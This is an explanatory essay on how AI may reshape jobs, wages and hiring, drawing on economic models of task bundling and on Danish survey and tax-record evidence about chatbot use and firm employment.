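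Garicano, writing on Silicon Continent, gives several reasons a job can be hard to split between AI and workers. Employers may not know in advance which tasks a customer will need. At a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own AI model for two years, a manager said that separating routine from delicate enquiries would require switching between AI and staff too often. One task may also help with another, as when a radiologist reads a scan better after speaking with the patient. And if AI drafts something that a person signs, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a mistake.

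Booking flights and hotels was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job, and employment of travel agents is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. Garicano contrasts accountants, who interpret tax law for a client and sign audits, with bookkeeping clerks, who record transactions. In 2013, Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of automation. Official US projections show employment through 2034 rising 5% for accountants and auditors and falling 6% for bookkeeping clerks.

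These examples fit the theory, but it is easy to call a bundle strong after the job has survived. To predict job losses, economists would have to measure in advance the cost of splitting jobs. According to *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), a talk summary from Markus' Academy, good research on which bundles will survive is still lacking.

### When a senior worker takes back a junior's tasks

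Even when a bundle is strong, someone else can lose a job. *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) ranks tasks by the expertise they need and lets employers decide how to group them. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer overpays when an expert does simple work. But if the employer gives the simple work to someone else, that person has to reconstruct what came before. Employers set the boundaries between jobs by weighing the overpayment against this extra work.

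Suppose a senior lawyer costs $150 an hour and a junior costs $50. Either can review the documents in a case in ten hours, but handing the work to the junior takes two hours of the senior's time, which costs $300.

| Who reviews the documents | Without AI (10 hours) | With AI (2 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior | $1,500 | $300 |
| Junior, including the handover | $800 | $400 |

Without AI, the firm saves $700 per case by using a junior. With AI, the handover costs more than the junior's lower wage saves, so the senior does the review. This takes the senior two hours, as long as the handover used to take. If the same happens with every junior task, the firm no longer needs the junior.

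But if AI summarises the case so well that the handover takes only half an hour, giving the junior the two-hour review costs $175 and the junior keeps the job. Gans shows more generally that AI can change the boundaries between jobs by preserving context, without automating any task. Automation splits a job if the machine has a standard interface, but can widen a mid-level job if running the machine requires the worker's knowledge of the context. Demirer and colleagues likewise say their model explains what determines how broad jobs are but doesn't predict whether AI will broaden or narrow them.

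### Why reallocation might come first

An employer that could save money with fewer workers may still keep them for a while. Suppose each of the 20 workers costs $60,000 a year, and dismissing one costs $30,000 in severance pay and legal fees. Cutting three jobs immediately would cost $90,000. If one worker leaves every six months, the employer can reach 17 people in a year and a half without dismissing anyone. Over that time it would pay $180,000 for three worker-years it doesn't need. Waiting is cheaper if the extra workers produce more than half of what they cost, so the employer has a reason to find other work for them.

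Uncertainty about AI also gives employers a reason to delay layoffs. Suppose that keeping a surplus worker for a year costs $20,000 after subtracting the value of their work, and that hiring and training a replacement would cost $30,000. If the employer will learn at the end of the year whether it needs the worker, dismissing them now is cheaper only if the chance of needing them is below two in three.

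The same uncertainty discourages hiring, because a new employee may no longer be needed a year later. Employers can keep their current staff and still reduce the number of jobs by leaving vacancies unfilled. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 26,800 teller openings a year as tellers move to other occupations or retire. The projected fall in teller employment is about 4,500 jobs a year, so banks could make the entire cut without dismissing anyone.

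Where laws make it expensive to dismiss workers, employers may rely more on reducing hiring. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026), a review, describes a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey of hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries. Advertisements fell by 6.1% in occupations highly exposed to AI, and the fall appeared larger where employment protection was stricter. The evidence for that difference is weak because it rests on only 39 countries.

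Redrawing jobs may also save little at first. In Gans's model, a small improvement in technology shifts tasks between jobs roughly in proportion to its size, but the saving from shifting them grows with the square of its size. If the improvement is half as large, about half as many tasks shift, and shifting them saves about a quarter as much. Even a modest cost of reorganising could therefore delay the change until the technology had improved a lot.

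Without switching costs, there would be no reason for delay. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) leaves these costs out of its basic model, and in that model the best mix of people and AI changes in sudden jumps as AI gets cheaper.

*Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for whole positions. When AI cost 70% of the human wage, firms expanded from 250 positions to 312, but 12.2 fewer people had jobs on average. When dismissals were too expensive for firms to make any, the loss was still 5.0, because AI filled many of the openings. Dismissals accounted for the other 7.2, which is most of the loss. The simulation doesn't show whether firms would rearrange tasks before replacing people, because AI can only take a whole position.

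The models therefore give specific reasons why job cuts might be delayed, but they don't show that employers will reallocate time first and cut jobs later. Demirer and colleagues assume that jobs are fixed in the short run, so their model can't test that sequence. The sequence remains a conjecture for generative AI, and it is least convincing for employers with high staff turnover or no useful work to fill the saved time.

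### When agents do whole sequences of tasks

The reasons for keeping workers may weaken as AI agents take over whole sequences of tasks. Suppose an agent does all the drafting, data analysis and administration in the 40-hour example. The worker still spends 12 hours with clients and now spends 4 hours checking the agent's work, so each unit of output needs 60% less labour. If sales don't change, the employer needs 8 people instead of 20.

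Extra demand also becomes less effective at saving the remaining jobs. In the table below, labour starts as half of all costs, the AI is free, and the price falls in line with total cost.

| Labour saved per unit | Fall in price | Jobs left, elasticity 1 | Jobs left, elasticity 2 | Elasticity needed to keep all 20 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 7.5% | 18.4 | 19.9 | 2.1 |
| 60% | 30% | 11.4 | 16.3 | 2.6 |
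| 90% | 45% | 3.6 | 6.6 | 3.9 |

The other half of the costs limits how far the price can fall, so each further saving in labour brings in too few new customers to replace the lost work, unless demand is very elastic. If agents eventually do all the work, extra sales create no jobs.

Agents could also make it easier to fit AI into a business. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) assumes that each additional task is harder to integrate than the last. A firm that considers only its own costs automates a share s ÷ k of its tasks, where s is the saving per task and k measures the difficulty of integration. If s is 0.6 and k is 1.2, the firm automates half its tasks, and if agents then halve k to 0.6, it automates all of them.

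In the same model, demand might fall rather than rise, because workers who lose their jobs spend less on the industry's products. A firm that automates gets all the savings but bears only part of the lost sales, so firms together may cut more jobs than is good for their own profits.

Employers' reasons for waiting may also disappear as workers leave and firms learn how reliable the agents are. Imas argues that once only one or two of a worker's tasks remain, automating them saves the whole wage. On this view, a period in which workers shift their time to other tasks is not evidence that their jobs are safe.

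Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said that AI could eliminate up to half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Garicano's essay on Silicon Continent. But in May 2026, Gans reports, Amodei suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, "everyone does the 10 percent of the job". To stay fully employed on that 10%, workers would have to produce ten times as much or do the remaining work far more thoroughly.

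Garicano rejects the forecast of mass job loss because organisations need people with authority. A building contract may specify a completion date but not what happens when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Someone has to decide, and others accept the decision more readily if they can sue, fire or blame that person. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire this kind of authority, but the legal institutions for it don't yet exist. This is a good argument that firms will need some people, but a weaker argument that they will need as many as they do now, since one manager can be responsible for the work of several AI agents.

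Garicano also agrees with part of the case for job losses. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarises, he calls unbundling the real threat to workers and expects cheaper coordination to leave only shells of jobs. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether agents will make jobs cheaper to split. At the Chinese customer service firm, staff kept the routine enquiries because switching between AI and people was too costly. An agent that could also handle delicate enquiries would remove the need to switch.

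Radiology is the usual example of a wrong prediction of job loss. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton warned that AI would displace radiologists, but the specialty is now hiring at record levels. So far, though, the AI tools in radiology mostly assist a doctor. Garicano distinguishes such tools from AI that can finish a task alone, much as cruise control differs from a self-driving car. Radiologists have done well with AI assistants, but that is weaker evidence about how autonomous systems would affect their jobs.

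Another reply is that people can be worth employing even if AI is better at every task. Serôdio, in *Even superhuman AI may not replace jobs*, points out that computing power is limited, so firms may do best to use it where AI's advantage is greatest and leave other tasks to people. Serôdio acknowledges that labour's share of output would still fall. The argument also leaves open which tasks people would keep, so it can't show that any particular job would survive.

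Serôdio's argument about timing is stronger. Firms took about forty years to get the productivity gains from electricity because they had to redesign their factories, and the factory system took half a century to displace weaving at home. Employers may need to make similar changes before agents can replace whole jobs. New firms could move faster because they can organise work around agents from the start and have no staff to dismiss. If they win customers from older firms, those firms could lose jobs before they reorganise.

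## Who gains and who loses when a job changes but survives?

A worker can keep a job but earn less. Employers pay for the skills they use, and automation changes which skills a job uses. When software processes a law firm's documents, a lawyer whose strength was document work loses an advantage, while a colleague who is better with clients gains one. Freund and Mann (2026), in *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, call this kind of shift in tasks within a job "job transformation" and model its effect on pay.

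### Pay as a weighted average of skills

In the model, whoever takes a job has to do all the tasks in it that machines don't. Most economists are probably better at data analysis than at email, but they still have to answer their email. Each task has a weight, which equals its share of the worker's time, and workers differ in how good they are at each task. Leaving out random variation, a worker's pay is

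log wage = pay level of the occupation + sum over tasks of (weight × log skill)

If a machine takes over a task, its weight drops to zero and the other weights grow in proportion. For example, an occupation might have weights of 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. If the first task is gone, the other three become 0.5, 0.125 and 0.375. Pay then changes by

change in log wage = change in the occupation's pay level + old weight of the automated task × (average log skill at the remaining tasks − log skill at the automated task)

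where the average uses the new weights. The first part is the same for everyone in the occupation. It combines the displacement and productivity effects with any change in the price of what the occupation produces. The second part differs from worker to worker, and it is negative for anyone who was better at the automated task than at the rest of the job.

### Two workers in the same job

The 40-hour job described earlier has 10 hours of drafting, 10 of data analysis, 12 of client meetings and 8 of administration. One worker is about 27% more productive than average at drafting, another is about 22% more productive than average at client meetings, and both are average at everything else. If an average colleague earns $1,000 a week, each of them earns $1,062 in the model.

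Now suppose AI does all the drafting, with no prompting or checking, for 30% less than an average worker's drafts cost. Everyone divides the ten freed hours among their other tasks in proportion to the time they already spend on each, so client meetings grow from 12 hours to 16.

| Weekly pay | Average colleague | Strong at drafting | Strong at client meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $1,000 | $1,062 | $1,062 |
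| AI drafts, price of the work unchanged | $1,126 | $1,126 | $1,220 |
| AI drafts, price falls by 8.5% | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,083 |

The strong drafter loses the advantage over average colleagues in both cases, but takes a pay cut only in the second, where competition passes the whole saving on to customers. In that case, the strong drafter's pay falls by 6%, while pay for the worker who is good with clients rises by 2%. Both keep the same job and hours, and a study of average pay in the occupation might find almost no change.

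### Estimating skills that nobody records

Surveys don't usually measure how good people are at each of their tasks, so Freund and Mann infer it from pay and job choices. In their example, software engineers write code, while economists write both code and prose. If someone has done both jobs, Freund and Mann can infer how well they code from their pay as an engineer, and then use that and their pay as an economist to infer how well they write. If someone has only been an economist, that choice suggests they don't code well enough for engineering to be the better option.

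Freund and Mann sorted about 19,000 O\*NET task descriptions into 38 kinds of task and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on each kind. They combined these estimates with data from the NLSY79 survey on the job and pay histories of 6,033 Americans from 1979 to 2018.

The fitted model matches the sizes of occupations well (a correlation of 0.94 with the data) but their average pay less well (0.49). Differences between occupations account for 30% of the variation in wages in the data but only 13% in the model, so the model overstates the share of variation within occupations. This is a reason for caution about its main results, which are about differences between people in the same occupation.

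### Moderate and high exposure

Freund and Mann project how pay would change if language models took over part of each kind of task. They set that part equal to the share of detailed tasks within each kind that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. These projections do not measure how AI has already affected pay.

On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain and workers in highly exposed ones lose, because people tend to choose jobs that suit them. Freund and Mann write in slides from March 2026 that low exposure lets workers focus on what they are best at, while at high exposure machines take over that work. When they hold the task weights fixed, so that jobs don't change, the pattern of gains at moderate exposure and losses at high exposure disappears.

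Outcomes vary widely around the average, and the biggest gains and the biggest losses both go to people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who gain were in the job for some reason other than the tasks AI takes over. Some of those who lose are "trapped" because the other jobs they could plausibly take rely on the same skills, so pay falls there too. For example, a strong drafter gains little by moving to another job that used to involve a lot of drafting. People who move into highly exposed occupations tend to gain, because the tasks that had kept them out are now automated.

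The finding about who stays is not settled. In a 2025 version of their paper, Freund and Mann held the price of each occupation's output fixed and found that workers who left for another occupation lost the most.

Data on an earlier technological change give some support to the idea of trapped workers. Ek (2025), in *Worker specialization and the consequences of occupational decline*, found that generalists were more likely than specialists to leave routine work, and that their wages then grew about as fast as those of similar people who had started in other occupations. Specialists mostly stayed, and their wages grew more slowly.

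Freund and Mann also project that workers will earn more for social skills and nonroutine manual skills, such as those of the skilled trades, and less for analytical skills. Since high earners tend to have stronger analytical skills, low earners would gain slightly more than high earners.

### Losing the hardest task or an easier one

Automation can also affect pay by changing who can do the job. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) rank tasks by the expertise they require and assume that anyone who can do a harder task can also do every easier one. The hardest task left to people then determines who can enter the occupation.

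Suppose 100,000 people in a city could handle a job's client meetings, 40,000 of them could also analyse its data, and 10,000 of those could also draft its contracts. Only those 10,000 qualify for the job. If AI takes over the contracts, 40,000 people qualify, so more people enter the occupation, which puts downward pressure on pay. If AI takes over the data analysis instead, still only the same 10,000 people qualify, and they can spend the freed time on contracts and clients, which raises their pay.

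The effect on workers depends on which tasks are automated, as well as what share. In lecture slides at MIT, Autor considers an occupation that loses 25% of its tasks to automation. Productivity rises whichever tasks are automated. If they are the expert tasks, employment rises and wages stay level or fall. If they are the inexpert tasks, employment stays level or falls and wages rise.

Autor and Thompson illustrate this with two American occupations. Both did a lot of routine work that computers took over. Accounting clerks were left with problems that require specialised knowledge, and inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing. These figures are observed, and pay is adjusted for inflation:

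| | Jobs in 1980 | Jobs in 2018 | Change | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −31% | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% | $14.30 | $12.43 | −13% |

A pattern in two occupations could be a coincidence, so Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 occupations that cover US civilian employment. They compared official task lists from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They measured the expertise in each task by scoring the words in its description, without judging the task's content. A word counts as expert if it is rare in ordinary English and usually appears in the context of one field, such as plumbing or engineering.

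Between 1980 and 2018, relative wages fell and employment rose in occupations that lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones. In occupations that lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones, relative wages rose and employment fell. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Pay and employment both rose in occupations that gained tasks, while in those that lost tasks, employment fell but pay did not.

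Many things other than automation can change an occupation's tasks over four decades, so Autor and Thompson also predicted each occupation's change in expertise by assuming that computers removed all the routine tasks it had in 1977. The predictions matched later changes in tasks, pay and employment, which makes it more likely that automation was a cause.

The evidence is weaker on what happened to individual workers, because the figures compare whoever held the job in 1980 with whoever held it in 2018. If the least skilled accounting clerks left, average pay would have risen even if those who stayed got no raise. The 39% increase also doesn't reflect what happened to clerks who lost their jobs.

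In the city example, automating an easier task leaves the number of qualified people unchanged, so it doesn't explain the loss of half a million accounting clerk jobs. Employers may have added harder tasks that fewer people could do, or software may have let fewer clerks do all the bookkeeping that anyone wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the second explanation is plausible, but their model rules it out by assuming that demand is elastic enough for increased sales to make up for the saved labour.

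*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) predicts that AI will make some occupations harder to enter while making others easier to enter. This prediction is based on theory and on historical data that end before generative AI.

### Workers who learn and move

In both models, a worker's skills never change, which may be too pessimistic about people in exposed jobs. In an interview with McKay (2026), *How much of your job will AI take over?*, Freund suggests that people may choose such jobs partly because they are good at learning. If so, moving to another job might not be so hard for them.

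Althoff and Reichardt (2026), in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, model workers who build skills by doing tasks a little beyond their current ability. In each period, workers choose an occupation by weighing its pay, what it would teach them, and the cost of switching.

AI can make people faster at a task (augmentation), take it over (automation) or lower the skill it requires (simplification). Althoff and Reichardt added simplification because experiments have found that AI helps less skilled workers most. In Autor and Thompson's model, a job gets easier to enter only when a machine takes over its hardest task. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, simplification lets people keep doing that task with less skill than before.

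They estimated the model on the survey that Freund and Mann used and projected the effects of slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI. In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28%, and the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to wages at the 10th falls by 24%. For example, a ratio of 5 would fall to 3.8.

Simplification causes most of the narrowing, while automation and augmentation cause most of the rise in average wages. The occupations that grow most are often those where relative pay falls most, because AI makes the work easier and more people can do it. An experienced worker in such an occupation may keep the job and become more productive but lose the extra pay that came from having a rare skill.

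Learning helps workers adapt, but if AI makes tasks easier, workers have less reason to build skills. Average skill levels then fall, which offsets some of the growth in wages. Even so, current workers are projected to gain the equivalent of 15% to 45% of lifetime wages in the moderate scenario. The least skilled workers gain the most. Gains vary most among older workers, because only some of them happen to have skills that remain useful.

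These projections assume that everyone adopts AI, but lower-skilled workers have been slower to adopt it. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs estimated from current use, the gap between high and low wages still narrows, by 15%, but average wages rise by 0.3% instead of 28%. The model is therefore a poor guide to how much average pay will rise.

### What the three models hold fixed

| | Freund and Mann | Autor and Thompson | Althoff and Reichardt |
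|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' skills | Fixed, a separate skill for each kind of task | Fixed, on a single scale | Five kinds, which grow with experience |
| What technology does to a task | Takes it over | Takes it over | Takes it over, speeds it up or simplifies it |
| Can workers change occupation? | Yes | Yes, if they have the expertise | Yes, at a cost |
| Main results on pay | Projected effects of AI | Observed US changes, 1980–2018 | Projected effects of AI |

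Freund and Mann assume that firms can rent as many machines as they like at a constant price, while Autor and Thompson's model fixes the total amount of capital. As in the hundred-task example, wages rise more easily under the first assumption. All three models also assume that the grouping of tasks into jobs is fixed. An employer that can split up the job might give all the client meetings to the worker who is best at them and no longer need the strong drafter.

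In both AI projections, low earners gain more than high earners, but the projections are not independent because they use job and pay histories from the same survey and rely on ratings of what AI could do rather than records of what it has done. They differ on which skills will lose value. Freund and Mann project a lower return to analytical skills in general, whereas Althoff and Reichardt expect verbal skills to lose the most value and mathematical skills to keep much of theirs.

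Both projections also depend on people moving into occupations that AI has changed. Researchers can check whether AI users are making such moves in countries that track workers between jobs, such as Denmark.

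## What did Danish workers and employers do with the time saved?

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked a survey about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT to Danish tax records, which list every employee's monthly earnings, hours, occupation and employer. By late 2024, most workers who saved time by using chatbots said they would spend it on other tasks, and neither pay nor hours had changed measurably. A study by economists at Denmark's central bank found that by late 2025 small firms using AI were hiring less.

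### 25,000 workers in 11 occupations

In November 2024, Statistics Denmark began sending survey invitations to 115,000 people through the digital mailbox that every Dane has. They worked as accountants, customer support staff, financial advisers, HR professionals, IT support staff, journalists, legal professionals, marketing professionals, office clerks, software developers or teachers. Each occupation includes at least one task that a chatbot could speed up. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces completed the survey.

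That is only 22% of those invited, and people who are keen on AI may have been more likely to answer. To check, the researchers randomly varied the lottery prize for taking part, from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. The extra people who answered because of larger prizes used chatbots about as often as the rest. But even the largest prize raised the response rate only from 20% to 23%, so people who never answer surveys could still be different.

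About 43% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use chatbots, 21% said it was allowed, and 6% said it was banned. Among workers whose employer provided no encouragement, company chatbot or training, about 40% had used a chatbot for work at least once and 7% used one daily. Among those whose employer provided all three, 93% had used one at least once and 28% used one daily.

Humlum and Vestergaard define a user as anyone who has ever used a chatbot for work, so their averages combine people who tried ChatGPT a few times with people who rely on it every day.

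### Where the time went

About three-quarters of users said chatbots saved them time. The researchers estimated how much by combining how often people used a chatbot with how much time they said it saved on those days. For example, they counted someone who used a chatbot once a week and saved 15 minutes to an hour as saving 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. The average saving across all users was 3%.

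The table shows the estimates for some of the occupations. The last four columns cover only users who saved time, and people could choose more than one answer.

| Occupation | Share of working time saved | More time on other tasks | More of the same task | More breaks | More leisure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing professionals | 6.1% | 86% | 34% | 9% | 8% |
| Software developers | 5.6% | 84% | 37% | 8% | 8% |
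| Customer support | 3.0% | 78% | 37% | 9% | 8% |
| Accountants | 1.6% | 82% | 29% | 7% | 3% |
| Teachers | 0.7% | 85% | 15% | 10% | 4% |
| All 11 occupations | 3.0% | 85% | 29% | 7% | 6% |

The 85% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because the survey asked people what they expected to do, not what they had done. The question began "If AI chatbots save time on a task, do you expect to". "Other tasks" could also mean tasks they already had or new ones, so the answers don't show whether the saved time would go to the rest of the existing job or to new activities.

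The savings were also small. AI freed six hours per worker in the earlier example, but 3% of a 40-hour week is only 1.2 hours. Twenty workers saving that much would free 24 hours a week, less than one full-time job. Twenty marketing professionals would free about 49 hours, slightly more than one job.

### New tasks, and who has them

The survey also asked whether chatbots had increased people's workload, either with more of the same tasks or with new kinds of task. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users reported new tasks. Where employers combined encouragement, a company chatbot and training, 17% to 18% did. In the study's regression estimates, the figure was about 12% with encouragement alone and 16% with training alone.

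People described their new tasks in their own words, and the researchers sorted the ones related to AI into three groups. The shares add up to slightly more than 100%, perhaps because some tasks fit two groups.

| Kind of AI task | Share of new AI tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generating content | 42% | A marketing professional prompts a chatbot for product descriptions; a journalist uses one to outline an article |
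| Oversight | 35% | A developer tests code that AI wrote; a teacher looks for homework that AI wrote |
| Integration | 26% | A support worker adds newly solved problems to the company chatbot; a teacher redesigns exams |

Not all of these tasks are clearly new. Writing product descriptions with a chatbot is arguably an old task done in a new way. Integration may be temporary, since a company sets up its chatbot only once, although someone has to keep it up to date. Oversight is more likely to last, because people have to check AI's work as long as it makes mistakes.

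Between 9% and 47% of the new tasks people described, depending on the occupation, had no direct link to AI. These included meeting customers and taking on work because time had become available, which is consistent with workers using the time saved for other tasks.

About 4% of workers who didn't use chatbots said the tools had added to their workload. Among teachers who had never used one, 10% said so, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use of AI. Teachers who used chatbots saved only 0.7% of their time, or about 17 minutes in a 40-hour week, and checking homework for AI could easily take longer than that. The survey didn't measure how long new tasks took, so it is unclear whether chatbots saved teachers any time overall.

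Humlum and Vestergaard see the new tasks as support for the theory that technology creates work for people as well as removing it. The survey supports only part of that theory, because the reinstatement effect requires higher demand for labour, and a worker taking on an extra task for the same pay and hours is not evidence of that. The survey also had no question about which tasks people had dropped. Someone who swapped an old task for a new one and kept the same total workload might have answered that nothing had changed, so the true share of workers with new tasks could be higher.

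### Comparing changes in pay

In late 2024, workers who used chatbots with their employer's encouragement earned about 9% more than comparable non-users, and other users earned about 4% more. These gaps don't show that using AI raised earnings, because the same people already earned more before ChatGPT launched in November 2022.

To deal with this, the researchers used difference-in-differences, which compares changes in pay instead of levels, so it doesn't matter that users earned more to begin with. Suppose users' pay rose by 8% between November 2022 and December 2024, and the pay of non-users in the same occupation, with similar age and experience, rose by 7%. The estimated effect of using chatbots is the difference between the two increases, or 1 percentage point.

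The method assumes that without chatbots, pay would have grown at the same rate in both groups. The researchers checked this against the two years before ChatGPT and found that users' pay was already growing slightly faster, so they subtracted that earlier trend from their main estimates.

The study found no effect of chatbot use on pay, hourly wages, hours worked or the chance of having a job. Its estimates rule out an average effect on pay of more than 2% in either direction. The results were the same for people who used chatbots daily, people who said they saved more than an hour on the days they used one, and people who had new AI tasks. No occupation showed a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are less precise. In line with the records, 97.7% of users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

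Workplaces that encouraged chatbots also had no measurable change, compared with other workplaces, in total hours, the wage bill, hiring, departures or the share of staff aged 22 to 25. High dismissal costs are unlikely to explain this, because hiring and firing are about as cheap in Denmark as in the United States.

Official hours may miss some changes, however, because a salaried employee who finishes early on Fridays may still have the same recorded hours. Of the workers who saved time, 6% expected to take more leisure.

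### Moves into better-paid occupations

The one difference between users and non-users was that users were more likely to change occupation. The researchers took the occupation each person had in December 2024 and tracked how many hours they had worked in it since 2021. A clerk who moved into IT support in 2023, for example, would have no IT support hours before the move and full-time hours after it.

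By December 2024, chatbot users' hours in their latest occupation had risen by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours. This is equivalent to four more users in every hundred changing occupation. Subtracting earlier trends reduces the difference to 1.3% for users overall, and the adjusted figure for people who used chatbots daily is 4.1%.

The link was strongest for people who moved into IT support and weaker for office clerks. The researchers found no link for teachers or accountants, who need years of formal education. This fits the idea that chatbots help newcomers do work they haven't been trained for. Users who changed occupation also moved, on average, to occupations more exposed to AI, a kind of move that Freund and Mann projected would tend to benefit workers.

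Pay grew 12 percentage points faster for users who switched than for other Danes who had jobs at both dates. If four in a hundred users gained 12%, average pay among users would rise by about 0.5%, which is too little for the study to detect.

Chatbots probably did not cause the whole 12-point gain. People often get a raise when they change jobs, so a fairer comparison would be with non-users who also changed occupation. The move to better-paid types of work accounts for only 3 of the 12 points. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that the direction of cause is also unclear. A chatbot may help someone get a new job, or someone in a new job may start using a chatbot because they have a lot to learn.

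The survey also left out anyone who had already moved to other work, because it sampled people who were in the 11 occupations in June 2024. To look for such moves, the researchers followed people who had been at the same workplaces since before ChatGPT. Those whose employers encouraged chatbot use were no more likely than others to leave their original occupation.

### One survey, two interpretations

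An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), used the same 2024 survey but drew a different conclusion. Using pay records up to June 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard ruled out average effects above 1% and concluded that their findings "challenge narratives of imminent labor market transformation". They gave two reasons for the lack of an effect: chatbots saved users only 2.8% of their time, and by workers' own estimates, only 3% to 7% of the time saved turned into higher earnings.

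The 2026 version added six months of records and the results on changes of occupation. It describes a large reorganisation of work that has not affected pay, and concludes that "technological change reshapes work well before it surfaces in earnings or hours". In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, a summary by RFBerlin, the research institute that published the paper, Humlum says that headline figures on employment and wages "will miss the transformation already underway". The average time saving of 3% has moved to the paper's appendix.

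Both interpretations fit the data, but the earlier one needs fewer assumptions. Humlum and Vestergaard cite other studies in which 5% to 15% of a firm's productivity gain reaches its workers' pay. If saving 3% of working time makes users about 3% more productive, their pay should rise by 0.15% to 0.45%. A study that can only rule out effects above 2% would not detect a rise that small.

Even if employers had cut staff in proportion to every hour saved, the study might not have detected it, because the difference between workplaces would have been small. According to the 2025 version, 83% of workers used chatbots where employers encouraged it, compared with 47% elsewhere. If users saved 3% of their time in both cases, the share of working time saved would be only about 1.1 percentage points higher where employers encouraged chatbots (36% × 3%). If users saved 4% with encouragement and 2% without,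 the difference would be about 2.4 points.

The lack of job losses is weak evidence that employers chose to rearrange tasks instead of cutting jobs, because workers had saved little time for employers to use either way. The results for heavy users are more informative, because saving an hour a day is enough to notice.

The claim about order is weaker still. To show that tasks change before pay does, a study has to observe both changes, and in these data pay had not yet changed. The researchers also tracked pay every month from 2021, but for tasks they relied on people's judgement, at one point in time, of what chatbots had changed. They suggest that stable pay and hours may give workers room to rearrange their tasks, but call this a conjecture. They also liken the pattern to a productivity J-curve, in which firms spend on reorganising before they see the gains.

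### Who chose to use AI?

Workers chose whether to use a chatbot, so users may differ from non-users in ways the records don't show. To reduce this problem, the researchers also compared workers whose employers encouraged chatbots with all other workers, whether or not each person used one. Pay again grew at the same rate in both groups.

Employers also chose whether to encourage chatbot use. Firms that did were slightly younger and more productive, but firms' observable characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Similar firms often had different policies, which makes the comparison between them more believable.

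Enthusiasm for AI could also distort workers' answers about their tasks. An enthusiastic worker may notice the employer's encouragement, overestimate the time saved and describe ordinary work as a new AI task. Humlum and Vestergaard tested for this by replacing each worker's report of whether the employer encouraged chatbot use with colleagues' reports.

| Increase linked to encouragement, among users | Worker's own report of encouragement | Colleagues' reports |
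|---|---|---|
| Saved time | 10 points | 5 points |
| Has new tasks | 4.5 points | 11 points |

The link between encouragement and new tasks became stronger, so new tasks probably reflect what happens at a workplace and not only how enthusiasts see their jobs. The link between encouragement and time saved halved and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The time savings may therefore depend more on individual perception, which was wrong among the software developers in METR's trial.

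### Effects on everyone at once

Difference-in-differences cannot detect an effect that is the same for users and non-users. If chatbots lowered everyone's pay by 2%, the difference between the groups would not change and the estimated effect would be zero. Economists call this the missing intercept problem.

The researchers have three reasons to think that no large effect of this kind had occurred. The 11 occupations' share of all hours worked in Denmark stayed at about 20%. In their economic model, users affect non-users only if users' own pay or employment changes, and neither had changed. And 99.5% of non-users said that chatbots had not affected their earnings.

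The steady share of hours is the most convincing of these, although a gain in one occupation could offset a loss in another. The model leaves out some ways AI could reduce demand. For example, if a shop uses ChatGPT to write its advertisements instead of paying a marketing agency, the agency loses work even if nobody there uses AI. Employers might also stop hiring because they expect AI to improve, whether or not they have adopted it. Finally, workers cannot easily tell what they would have earned in a world without chatbots.

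### Danish firms by late 2025

The pay records in the study end in December 2024, and AI use has grown a lot since then. The share of Danes who use generative AI professionally rose from just under 24% in October 2023 to just over 56% in December 2025, according to *The use of AI is increasing* (Elbrønd, 2026).

In *AI Adoption and Firm Size*, a working paper from the central bank, Bonin, Darougheh and Kuchler (2026) followed firms for another year. They used an official survey of firms' technology to find those that first used AI in 2023, then compared each firm's employment with its earlier trend. Employment fell further below trend at firms that adopted AI than at firms that did not. The difference was 6% after two years and 11% by late 2025. For a firm that would otherwise have had 20 employees, 11% is about two jobs.

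Employment at the firms fell below its earlier trend because they hired less, not because they laid people off. It was 25% below trend in occupations exposed to AI, compared with 7% in other occupations. Wages were unaffected. This is similar to the earlier example, in which an employer waits for three workers to leave and doesn't replace them.

Several differences could explain why this result seems to contradict the chatbot study, which found no effect on jobs. One is timing, since the gap nearly doubled during 2025. Another is firm size. The whole effect came from firms with the equivalent of fewer than 100 full-time employees, and only about 10% of the workers in the chatbot study were at private firms with fewer than 25 employees. The studies also define adoption differently. This one counts firms that reported using AI in 2023, which were early adopters, while the chatbot study counts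 employers that encouraged chatbots in late 2024, which were fairly typical.

The central bank study also has a selection problem. If firms that adopted AI early had been growing unusually fast, their growth might have slowed anyway, leaving them below their earlier growth path even if AI had no effect.

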